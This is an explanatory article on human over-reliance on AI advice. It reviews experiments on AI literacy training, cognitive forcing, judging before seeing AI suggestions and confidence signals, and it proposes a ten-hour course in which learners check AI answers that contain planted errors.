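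### Studies that only ask people about AI

The UOC study used questionnaires, which are much easier to give to a large class than a test with planted errors. It compared the answers of students who took a digital skills course in one semester with those of students who took it in the next. The second group also had training in generative AI and a guided debate. According to UOC, the training increased students' perceived knowledge and their awareness that they should verify what a model produces.

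With 929 students, a substantial difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups were different people surveyed at different times, and students may have learned more about AI between semesters without any course. The university credits the combination of training and debate, though it didn't test either one separately. In its headline, it promises "more critical and ethical use", which goes beyond the evidence because the researchers didn't observe anyone using AI.

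Ayre and colleagues used a stronger design, assigning people to groups at random. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For higher-risk questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The lessons made no clear difference for lower-risk questions.

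People had apparently learned to consider how much harm a wrong answer could do, since general suspicion would have lowered both ratings. That helps when deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all, or whether to check its answer. But people who say they wouldn't ask a risky question may still ask it when they're worried and can't get an appointment. The lessons also reduced trust in ChatGPT's responses, and the trial didn't test whether people became more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

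### When questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Clerc and colleagues gave their pupils one questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, their trust in it and how useful they found it, and another on how well they monitored their own thinking. Neither score predicted how well the pupils did on the science problems (the correlations were 0.01 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After correction for the number of statistical tests, the scores didn't predict the pupils' choice of prompts, follow-up questions or judgements of replies either.

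The workshop also changed pupils' overall answers to the questionnaire on AI only slightly, and no single part of the questionnaire showed a reliable change. If Clerc and colleagues had used only the questionnaire, they would have missed the difference in follow-up questions and concluded that the workshop had achieved almost nothing.

In the Estonian trial, the questionnaire alone would have been misleading in the other direction, because it suggested that the lesson had helped. Pupils who read the lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, rating themselves 3.42 out of 4, compared with 2.77 in the other group. They also felt they knew more about how it works. Yet they judged fewer answers correctly and rejected almost twice as many right answers. They didn't feel clearly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations, although much of the lesson was about them. Puppart and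 Aru suggest that pupils may already have known about these limitations.

People may also overrate themselves after any lesson about AI. Fan and colleagues gave participants a 15-minute tutorial in which they pretended to be a model in training. Afterwards, participants rated themselves higher on choosing a tool to program an AI, a skill that seems only loosely related to the role-play.

Some questionnaires measure the wrong thing. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, notes that many ask whether students agree with statements such as "I use generative AI tools to achieve X". A student who writes her own essay and uses AI only to test the essay's weaker claims would score low. Among 382 undergraduates, the users Hossain classed as "strategic", who were the most deliberate and critical group, had the lowest scores on every outcome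 measure.

Hossain blames the questions rather than the students, which is plausible. But the study relied on students' own reports of how their writing turned out, so it can't show that the strategic users wrote better essays.

Self-reports still have some value. In an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the French workshop, pupils who reported more critical views of AI used it better, for example by asking more follow-up questions. The workshop's questionnaire on AI had never been validated for pupils of that age. Trust in AI also predicted behaviour among Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, although they answered the questions about trust after the puzzles.

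*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* offers a possible reason why the results vary. People with higher AI literacy reported or showed more checking and were less likely to suspend their critical judgement. But once the analysis accounted for this vigilance, AI literacy had no clear direct link with harmful over-reliance. Knowing about AI may therefore help mainly when it leads people to check. These findings are correlations, so it may also be that careful people are more likely to learn about AI.

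### AI literacy and self-assessment

People who know a lot about AI may also overestimate how well they use it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools and assess their own performance. People with higher AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in these assessments. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

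People who do worst on a test usually overestimate their results the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared when people used AI, but that doesn't mean everyone had become accurate. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, quotes the researchers as saying that all the participants overestimated how well they had done.

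Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Someone can understand how a model predicts the next word and still not notice that its answer breaks one of the conditions in a logic problem. They may trust their result more because they believe they know how to use the tool.

Fernandes and colleagues didn't give people a course, so their result can't show that teaching AI literacy makes anyone overconfident. Confident people may instead be more likely to learn about AI. Someone who overestimates her total score may still know which of her answers to check.

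## Training compared with changing the order of work

Even physicians with 20 hours of training scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. An employer or a software company could change the procedure instead of adding training, for example by having people write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's. People then wouldn't have to remember a lesson when they decide.

In medicine, both approaches predate chatbots. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, distinguish educational strategies, which make clinicians aware of common pitfalls in advance, from cognitive forcing, which makes them think during the decision. A clinician might have to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such steps improve diagnosis more than education does.

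*Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* makes a similar case about antibiotics. It cites a meta-analysis in which education alone had no lasting effect on inappropriate prescriptions, and a large trial in which comparing clinicians with their peers cut prescribing for upper respiratory infections from 19.9% to 3.7%. Those before-and-after figures don't show how much prescribing would have fallen anyway. Overprescribing is also a different problem from failing to spot a wrong answer, so the argument needs evidence from people using AI.

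### Ways to interrupt acceptance

Four procedures are common in research on AI advice:

| Procedure | Intended effect | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | The person has a view to compare with the AI's, and looks again if they differ | She may know too little to form a useful view, or cling to a wrong one |
| Wait for the AI's answer | She forms a guess during the delay | She may spend the delay on something else |
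| Ask for the AI's answer when she wants it | She pays attention to advice she has requested, and doesn't resist it as unwanted | She may ask every time |
| See a warning or confidence rating on each case | She looks hardest at the answers most likely to be wrong | The rating may be wrong |

Ordinary chatbots already answer only on request, but that doesn't seem to protect people much from wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to open the chat while solving puzzles, and in the first experiment they still followed about 80% of the wrong answers they looked at.

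A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is the same beside right and wrong answers, so readers can't use it to decide which answers to suspect. In Skitka's flight experiment, displaying "Verify" with every recommendation had no effect.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing only delays the AI's answer. After the delay, the person still gets a complete answer and has to decide whether to accept it.

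### The first experiment on forcing with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 adults in the United States pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove. Otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

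Each participant worked with two designs chosen at random from six. One of the six had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the other three, the forcing designs, people either clicked a button to see the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion.

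The clearest results concern the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all the meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. On the complete decision, which also included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain. The three forcing designs didn't differ clearly, so the experiment can't show which works best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says Buçinca and colleagues required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs did that.

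Forcing didn't raise accuracy over all the meals, so small losses on right suggestions probably offset the gains on wrong ones. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and 67% with forcing. By these rough estimates, people's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.22 to 0.49, and they became less ready to accept suggestions (c went from −0.47 to −0.20). The 5-point loss could be due to chance, but forcing seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them more suspicious.

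### Dislike, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the dislike was mild on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed suggestions immediately (2.95 compared with 2.64). They found the task no harder, and their trust in the AI and wish to use the system often weren't reliably lower.

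The stronger evidence is that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. But this correlation doesn't show that the forcing steps caused the dislike, because someone who distrusts an AI for any reason will probably follow fewer of its wrong suggestions.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct complete decisions from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed such thinking more. In the other half, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant. The researchers warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

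The results for the ingredient to remove are less concerning. When the AI was wrong, correct choices rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoyed effortful thinking more, and from 9% to 26% among the others. A significant gain in only one group also doesn't show that the gains differed. Trust and liking clearly fell with forcing only among the people who enjoyed thinking more, so those who benefit from a step may be the ones who object to it.

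Forcing steps may not work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions by 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Writing a judgement first

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger test of answering first. The study randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One group judged each classroom scenario, saw AI advice, and then gave a final answer. The second group saw the advice first, answered, and then received a neutral prompt to reread the scenario before giving a final answer. The third group worked without AI.

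In each of the 12 scenarios, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons, and an answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a sign of low engagement and emphasised calling on pupils at random, while the good advice treated silence alone as weak evidence of that. Every participant with AI saw six good recommendations and six misleading ones.

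| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Yan reports that when the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high for people who judged first as for people who saw the advice first, with a 95% interval from 1.41 to 2.59. Odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. People who judged first had odds of 53.5 ÷ 46.5, or 1.15, and people who saw the advice first had odds of 37.3 ÷ 62.7, or 0.59. These figures give an odds ratio of about 1.93, which became 1.91 after adjusting for participants' scores on a test beforehand and the order of the scenarios.

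People who judged first were about 1.4 times as likely to be right (53.5% compared with 37.3%), not 1.91 times, because 1.91 is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. If 37.3% is the baseline, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to between 46% and 61% correct for people who judge first, so the benefit is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

When the advice was good, the odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13. The difference wasn't significant, but judging first could still reduce accuracy. If 66.2% of people who see good advice first are right, the interval corresponds to between 54% and 69% for people who judge first. Yan avoids claiming that the two procedures are equally good when the advice is sound.

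That loss matters because most AI advice is better than it was in this experiment, where half was misleading. On the unadjusted averages, judging first raises accuracy by 16 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the advice is right, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. The adjusted odds ratios imply a loss of about 4.5 points under good advice, which raises that threshold to about 22%. The experiment's data can't show which estimate is right.

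Judging first didn't make people doubt their wrong answers either. When they were wrong after misleading advice, their average confidence was 63%, compared with 65% for people who had seen the advice first.

### What the classroom scenarios leave open

Yan chose scenarios in which the misleading advice was plausible but conflicted with evidence on the page, so a participant who read carefully could find the conflict without looking anything up. The traveller with the outdated bag limit would have to check elsewhere. She may also remember the old limit herself, and then the chatbot's agreement would reassure her.

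The expert panel's choices were judgements about the best response, and other teachers might reasonably disagree with some of them. The same panel reviewed both the answers and the AI advice. Participants chose from lists and couldn't question the AI. Yan had drafted its advice with GPT-4 and then revised it.

The two procedures differed in more than order. People who judged first had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the others received the prompt to reread the scenario. Yan therefore can't tell whether the benefit came from thinking without advice, having an answer to compare with the advice, or being reluctant to change a recorded answer.

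People who record their own answer first can still give it up too easily. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions in a diabetes meal-planning experiment before seeing an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%), and when it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong ones (42%). No comparison group saw the AI's suggestions first, so the results don't show whether answering first gave people any protection against wrong suggestions.

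Written answers can be harder to protect from an AI's mistakes than multiple-choice ones. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people use a language model to write customer-support replies based on a document. People often added the AI's text to their own correct reply, even when the two conflicted. The forcing steps improved the replies overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from information the model had made up.

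### A traffic light on each recommendation

A confidence rating is meant to help people choose which answers to doubt, and Chen and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Accuracy rose significantly among people who could compare the AI's confidence with their own, but not among those who answered AI-generated questions designed to make them reflect. With only 18 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of the questions.

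Qazi and colleagues tested a more elaborate signal in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026. They gave 72 trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the cases. One group saw the advice alone, as in usual practice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

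The ratings came from three models, listed in the trial's registry entry as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also given the advice. The light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, though the true benefit could be small. The overall difference doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the flawed advice, made better use of the sound advice, or both. It also doesn't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure, which was the same for every case.

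How well such a light works depends heavily on whether the rating is right. Suppose a reader without a light accepts 80% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. With a light, she accepts 95% of the answers marked green and 30% of those marked red. The table compares two lights, each of which wrongly marks 10% of right answers red:

| Light | Wrong answers marked red | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
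|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 90% |
| Catches most errors | 90% | 36.5% | 88.5% |
| Misses most errors | 20% | 82% | 88.5% |

The light that misses most errors leaves her slightly worse off than having no light, because seeing green makes her more willing to accept the errors it missed. In this example, a light reduces over-reliance only if it marks more than about 23% of the wrong answers red.

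The rating may be less dependable in a hospital than it appeared in the study, because the models were rating advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The models might not recognise ChatGPT's own mistakes as easily, since models often miss the same errors.

Even an accurate light might not make the physicians better judges, because they could improve their decisions by paying attention to the colours without learning why a recommendation was wrong.

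### When nobody installs the procedure

A procedure protects people only where someone has installed it. A physician who opens ChatGPT at home won't see the traffic light, but she could still use a habit she had been taught. Answering a question before asking the AI needs no special software. The traveller could write down the bag size she expects before asking a chatbot, and check the airline's website if the chatbot gives a different size.

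Such a habit would help only if people kept answering first when nothing made them do so. None of these experiments tested that directly. Yan invited participants back after about two weeks but gave them new scenarios without AI, so the test couldn't show what they would do with a chatbot available. People who had judged first got 47.2% right, those who had seen advice first got 40.8%, and those who had worked without advice got 45.2%. The difference between the two AI groups could have been due to chance.

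The closest evidence comes from a small study by Ashktorab and colleagues, and it isn't encouraging. One of their forcing steps had people formulate their own reply before using the AI's. When this step was absent, the same people used more of the AI's text. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were compensating for the earlier effort. The study gives no sign that a lasting habit had formed, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because it was small and someone who hasn't written a reply naturally needs more of the AI's text.

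Procedures built into a system can lapse too. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist systems that slow them down. Someone who has to fill in an answer box can type anything to get past it. The researchers suggest using the strictest steps only for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help. That would save effort, but someone would first have to predict which decisions those are, just as a traffic-light system depends on predicting which answers are wrong.

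The evidence for procedures doesn't yet show that they work better than training. Neither Yan nor Buçinca and colleagues included a lesson for comparison. Qazi and colleagues required all their physicians to have had at least 10 hours of training, including practice in prompting and evaluation, so their trial shows what a signal added for people who were already trained. Pay and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers distinguish correct AI answers from incorrect ones without a lesson, but that experiment had no trained group.

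Researchers could compare the two directly by randomly assigning people to a lesson, a procedure, both or neither. They would test everyone with the procedures in place, and again some weeks later in an ordinary chat with no forced steps or signals. The procedure has an advantage in the first test because it is operating while people answer. Only the later test could show whether people had learned to check for themselves.

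## What a course in judging AI answers would contain

At least in the United States, schools tell pupils more about when they may use AI than about how to check its answers. Official frameworks now treat checking as a separate skill, but teachers and employers have to design the lessons themselves.

### What schools teach now

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a NORC survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in spring 2026. Only 26% said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate or trustworthy. Fewer have probably had a proper lesson, since a discussion can be brief, although Education Week describes the 26% as having been taught to do it.

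Common Sense Media (2026) got a much higher figure from a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 only a few weeks earlier:

| What pupils had heard about | March survey | April–May survey |
|---|---|---|
| When they may use AI for schoolwork | 73% | 44% |
| How to use AI safely | 56% | 30% |
| How to tell whether AI information is accurate | 51% | 26% |

All three figures fell by 25 to 29 points, but schools can't have dropped that much teaching in a few weeks. The two surveys used different questions and covered different age groups. The March survey counted anything pupils had heard from their school or a teacher, while the later one counted only discussions in class and had teenagers tick topics on a list. The share who have had some instruction in checking therefore depends heavily on what counts as instruction.

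Neither survey covered lessons in prompting, so we can't tell from them which skill schools favour. Teenagers seem to value evaluation more. Half of those in the later survey put fact-checking and critical thinking among the three skills that will matter most to them as adults, and 21% chose knowing how to use AI tools effectively.

In a 2024 survey covered by Education Week (2024), 55% of teenage AI users who had discussed AI's strengths and weaknesses in class said they checked its facts, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. But these are self-reports, and schools that discuss AI may differ in other ways. Pupils may also need more than a discussion. According to OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), the latest results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, point to a decline in students' ability to evaluate information critically.

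### What official documents cover

In June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026). The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes it as a common reference for teachers and policymakers. The framework has separate competences for prompting and evaluation. Prompting comes under directing generative AI to get feedback and refine results. Evaluation means deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces.

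Each competence comes with classroom exercises. In one evaluation exercise, pupils plan a visitor's day in their home town, are given AI restaurant recommendations, and check other sources to see whether any are outdated or invented. In a more advanced exercise, they check several AI accounts of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. Pupils have to justify both accepting and rejecting answers, so a teacher could use these exercises to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

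KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that the framework will contribute to PISA 2029, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time. Countries care about their PISA results, and if most of the information in the test is faulty, a country could raise its score by teaching pupils to distrust everything.

UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for students is less specific. It groups 12 competencies under a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and the design of AI systems, so neither prompting nor evaluation has a heading of its own.

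For workers, the clearest division is in the US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, which is voluntary guidance published in February 2026, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports. Two of its five content areas match the two skills:

| "Direct AI Effectively" | "Evaluate AI Outputs" |
|---|---|
| Give the background, audience and goal | Check facts against trusted sources |
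| Structure the prompt and specify a format | See whether the output covers the whole task |
| Supply relevant data and examples | Look for missing steps, bad logic and false assumptions |
| Use follow-up prompts to refine the result | Judge whether the output serves its purpose |
| Avoid vague or misleading wording | Apply one's own expertise and knowledge of the context |

The framework is less balanced on how to teach these skills. For hands-on learning, it suggests practising with prompts, including badly written ones, but it doesn't suggest practising evaluation with faulty answers. The nearest suggestion is comparing AI work with human work.

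EU law places only a weak duty on organisations to support AI literacy. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Neither the article nor the definition mentions prompting or checking an answer.

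Article 14 is more relevant to evaluation. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires the people overseeing them to be able to interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties aren't in force yet, and for stand-alone systems they now start in December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the most consequential of the amendments. Awareness of over-reliance isn't enough to prevent it, though, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong recommendations after learning about automation bias.

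### A ten-hour course

The course below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Its ten-hour length is a guess. Students still had much to learn after the five-hour Stanford lessons, so a course that also covers calculations, omissions and practice on errors should probably be longer than that.

| Unit | Exercise | Materials | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first (1 hour) | Write an answer, or what a good answer must include, then compare it with the AI's | Eight questions, some beyond the learners' knowledge, with AI answers in a separate file | A later assignment without a reminder: did they write something first? | Experiments that enforced the step; the habit is untested |
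| Splitting an answer into claims (1 hour) | Mark each claim and underline those on which a decision rests | Three long answers and an agreed list of their claims | A new answer: how many of the important claims did they find? | Judgement |
| Tracing sources (2½ hours) | Open the cited source, find the passage, then look for an independent source | Ten claims with links, some of which support the claim only partly or not at all | Five new claims, scored on the verdict and the evidence for it | Classroom trials, but with websites |
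| Testing (1½ hours) | Recalculate figures, or try a formula or program on a case with a known result | Budgets, unit conversions and short spreadsheets | Six worked answers, half of them right | Judgement |
| Practising on errors (3 hours) | Accept, correct or reject answers, with feedback | 47 answers, 11 of them faulty | 20 new answers, without feedback | Small experiments with other kinds of automated aid |
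| Choosing what to check (1 hour) | Spend ten minutes on an answer with too many claims to check | Answers with a rough checking time and cost of error for each claim | Losses avoided, compared with the best possible choice | Mostly theory |

Tracing sources is the best-supported lesson, but the course spends more time on practising on errors because that practice also uses every other skill in the course.

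In the unit on answering first, learners often won't know the answer, but they can write down what it should cover. A traveller who doesn't know the size limit for a cabin bag can still write that she needs the size limit, the weight limit and the rules for a second bag. She can't use this list to check whether the chatbot's size limit is right, but she can use it to notice if the answer leaves out the weight limit. Learners take a test about a week later to see whether they have kept the habit.

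For the last unit, learners need the rule about when a check pays, plus a way to rank checks when time is short. Dividing the expected saving by the cost gives the minutes saved for each minute of checking:

value per minute = (p × d × L) ÷ c

A five-minute check that saves 24 minutes on average saves 4.8 minutes per minute of checking, so it ranks above a one-minute check that saves 1.2 minutes, even though it takes longer. Learners can only guess at p, the chance of an error, but a rough ranking is enough to stop them spending their ten minutes on whatever comes first in the text.

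Teaching pupils to check only the two or three claims that matter in an AI answer differs from common classroom advice. *3 Ways Teachers Can Help Students Think Critically About AI* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that most experts recommend always fact-checking what AI generates. A pupil who takes this literally will either not finish her homework or soon give up checking. She can keep to the narrower rule if she has learned to pick out the claims that matter.

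The course has no separate unit on how models work, which some educators would object to. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people can't know when to rely on a system without a reasonably accurate idea of what it does. They want courses to make calibrated trust an explicit aim, and would have students sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then program it. They also cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. Almost 60% of its entries on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, involved only using a model invisibly, pressing buttons or deploying a model.

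Their aim is good, but they argue for their method without reporting a trial of it. A student who has programmed a decision tree may still not notice an outdated bag limit in an AI answer. In the ten-hour course, teachers would explain how a model works where this helps students predict an error, as with rules that have changed recently.

### Making an assignment with planted errors

A teacher can't simply ask a chatbot for wrong answers, because the results may be too easy to spot or accidentally right. A more careful method takes five steps:

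1. Put questions that the learners might really ask to a current model, and have someone who knows the subject check every answer. Any mistakes the model makes by itself are the most valuable material.
2. Change one thing in some of the right answers, without altering their length, tone or layout.
3. Make a harmless change of about the same size in the answers that will stay right. Otherwise learners may spot the faulty ones by a sentence that doesn't match the rest.
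4. Have two colleagues try the set. They should be able to find each error with the time and sources that learners will have, and they shouldn't find any in the sound answers.
5. Correct every error at the end of the session, so that nobody goes home believing one.

The errors should be of several kinds, because Bahner's trainees remained vulnerable to the kind of failure they hadn't practised on. An answer about cabin bags could contain any of these:

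| Planted error | Example | How a learner could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Last year's size limit | Open the airline's current rules |
| Source that doesn't support the claim | A link to the airline's page on checked luggage | Read the linked page |
| Wrong calculation | 55 cm converted to 24 inches | Convert it again (it is about 21.7 inches) |
| Omission | No mention of the weight limit | Compare the answer with a list of what it should cover |
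| Answer to another question | The limit for a more expensive fare | Reread the original question |

The three hours of practice would start with many faulty answers and end with few. In the first hour, learners judge 12 answers, six of them faulty, and find out after each one whether they were right. In the second, three of 15 answers are faulty, and in the third, two of 20, with feedback only at the end. The first hour resembles the bursts of frequent targets that helped people find targets in visual search but also raised false alarms. The later hours are meant to reduce false alarms, though it is a guess that they would.

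Learners should be told about both the errors they missed and the sound answers they rejected. If they are praised only for catching errors, the quickest way to earn praise is to reject everything. By the third hour, that would mean rejecting 18 good answers to catch two bad ones.

### The final test

Learners who know they are being tested on error detection will look for errors. To find out whether they check without being told to, the teacher has to put AI answers into assignments that are officially about something else. Over several weeks, each learner might receive 24 such answers, 18 sound and six faulty, and choose whether to use them. Some assignments would contain no faulty answers.

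Learners should agree at the start that some later material may contain mistakes, without being told which material or when. This notice may make them slightly more careful than usual, so the comparison group should get it too.

The marker then checks the finished work. A planted error left in the work counts as over-reliance. A sound answer that the learner threw out or spoiled counts as under-reliance. An omission counts as caught if she added what was missing. The marker should also note whether she identified the right problem, since someone can reject a faulty answer for a bad reason. The marker should record how long she took as well, because a course that halves the errors but doubles the time may not suit an office.

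An announced test is also useful, because comparing its results with those of the unannounced test shows why learners miss errors. If they catch most errors in the announced test but few in the unannounced one, they know how to check but don't do it, and more lessons in checking are unlikely to help. They may need a reason to check, or a procedure that requires it. If they do badly on both, they haven't learned the skill.

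Six faulty answers are too few to measure one person's skill accurately. If she accepts half of all wrong answers, her score on six has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A class of 25 gives 150 verdicts on faulty answers and a standard error of about 4 points, or somewhat more because learners vary in skill and errors vary in difficulty. A real difference between two such classes would have to be at least 16 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. An employer who wants to certify individuals would need about 25 faulty answers per person to reduce the standard error to 10 points. With the same mix of answers, each person would have to judge 100 answers in total, so an announced test with half the answers wrong is more practical.

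The test should be repeated after some months, and on another model. A change of model could lower scores even if nobody has forgotten anything, so half of the answers in the repeat should come from the original model and half from a newer one. For a hypothetical class, the results might look like this:

| Test | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 10% | 0.76 |
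| Just after it | 40% | 12% | 1.43 |
| Four months later, same model | 48% | 12% | 1.23 |
| Four months later, newer model | 60% | 12% | 0.92 |

The fall from 1.43 to 1.23 would be due to forgetting. The lower score on the newer model could mean that learners had got used to the old model's weaknesses, or that the new model's errors are harder for everyone to spot. Having an untaught class judge the same answers would show which. If that class scored 0.4 on the newer model, the course would still be helping a lot, but if it scored 0.9, the benefit wouldn't have carried over.

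Learners should not take the same test set twice, and each set should be the first test for some learners and a later one for others, so that higher scores on an easier set aren't mistaken for progress. The comparison group could spend its ten hours on prompting, with the same marks at stake. That would compare the two kinds of lesson directly, which the existing trials don't do.

### A school class, an office and a hospital

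A school could spread the ten hours over a term and use subjects pupils already study. History classes could begin with a question from Education Week, "Who fired the first shot at Lexington?" Historians have never settled it, so a chatbot is wrong if it confidently names one side. It gives a sound answer if it says the question is unsettled, even though that may seem unhelpful. According to Vilcarino, at least half of US states have laws promoting media literacy education, so many schools already have a place for such lessons.

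Schools have a particular reason to teach pupils the habit of answering before they see the AI's answer, instead of relying on software that enforces it. Of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's later survey who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. A chatbot on the school's account could make pupils answer first, but they could avoid it by switching devices too. Pupils also know less about most subjects than office or hospital staff know about their own fields, so a school course should spend more time on tracing sources and less on judging methods.

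A course taught in an office should use the organisation's own materials. Past contracts, reports and budgets with known answers make good exercises, and staff can practise on copies so that no planted error reaches a customer. For many questions, the independent source to check against will be an internal record or a colleague.

Not everyone in an office needs the whole course. The European policy think tank interface proposes three tiers of AI literacy under Article 4, based on how people use AI and what the consequences are. If this course used similar tiers, someone who drafts internal messages might need only the units on claims and on choosing what to check. Someone who prepares figures for customers would also need the units on sources and calculations. Someone whose advice affects who gets a loan or a job should take all ten hours and the repeated test.

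A hospital course should plant errors only in the records of invented patients. The errors would include a wrong dose, a missed allergy and outdated guidance. Staff would also keep a short list of items to look up every time, whatever the estimated chance of an error. Doctors are well placed to answer before they see the AI's answer, because they can usually form their own view of a case first.

Missed errors can kill, but rejecting good advice can harm patients too, so a hospital's test should score both. It should weight each mistake by the harm it would do and report separate figures for the two kinds. If the hospital trains half the staff first and tests everyone before the other half begins, it will also have an untrained comparison group, which the Pakistani trials lacked.

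### The place of prompting

Prompting would take perhaps one of the ten hours, spread across the units where it helps people judge an answer. In the first unit, learners practise asking the AI a question without revealing their own view, so that it can't copy their mistake. When they trace sources, they ask for a link to support each important claim. When they choose what to check, they can ask the model to list its least certain claims, then compare the list with the errors they already know about to see how reliable such lists are.

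Giving context, specifying a format and refining a draft belong in a separate lesson. People who use AI every day practice these skills anyway, because a reply in the wrong format is easy to notice and fix. Daily use doesn't teach them to spot an outdated limit in the same way, because a well-formatted reply can contain one without looking wrong.

The argument for teaching more prompting comes from the French workshop, after which pupils asked more follow-up questions. A teacher could use its exercise on incomplete prompts in the unit on splitting an answer into claims. Learners would list what was missing from the question before looking for what was missing from the answer.
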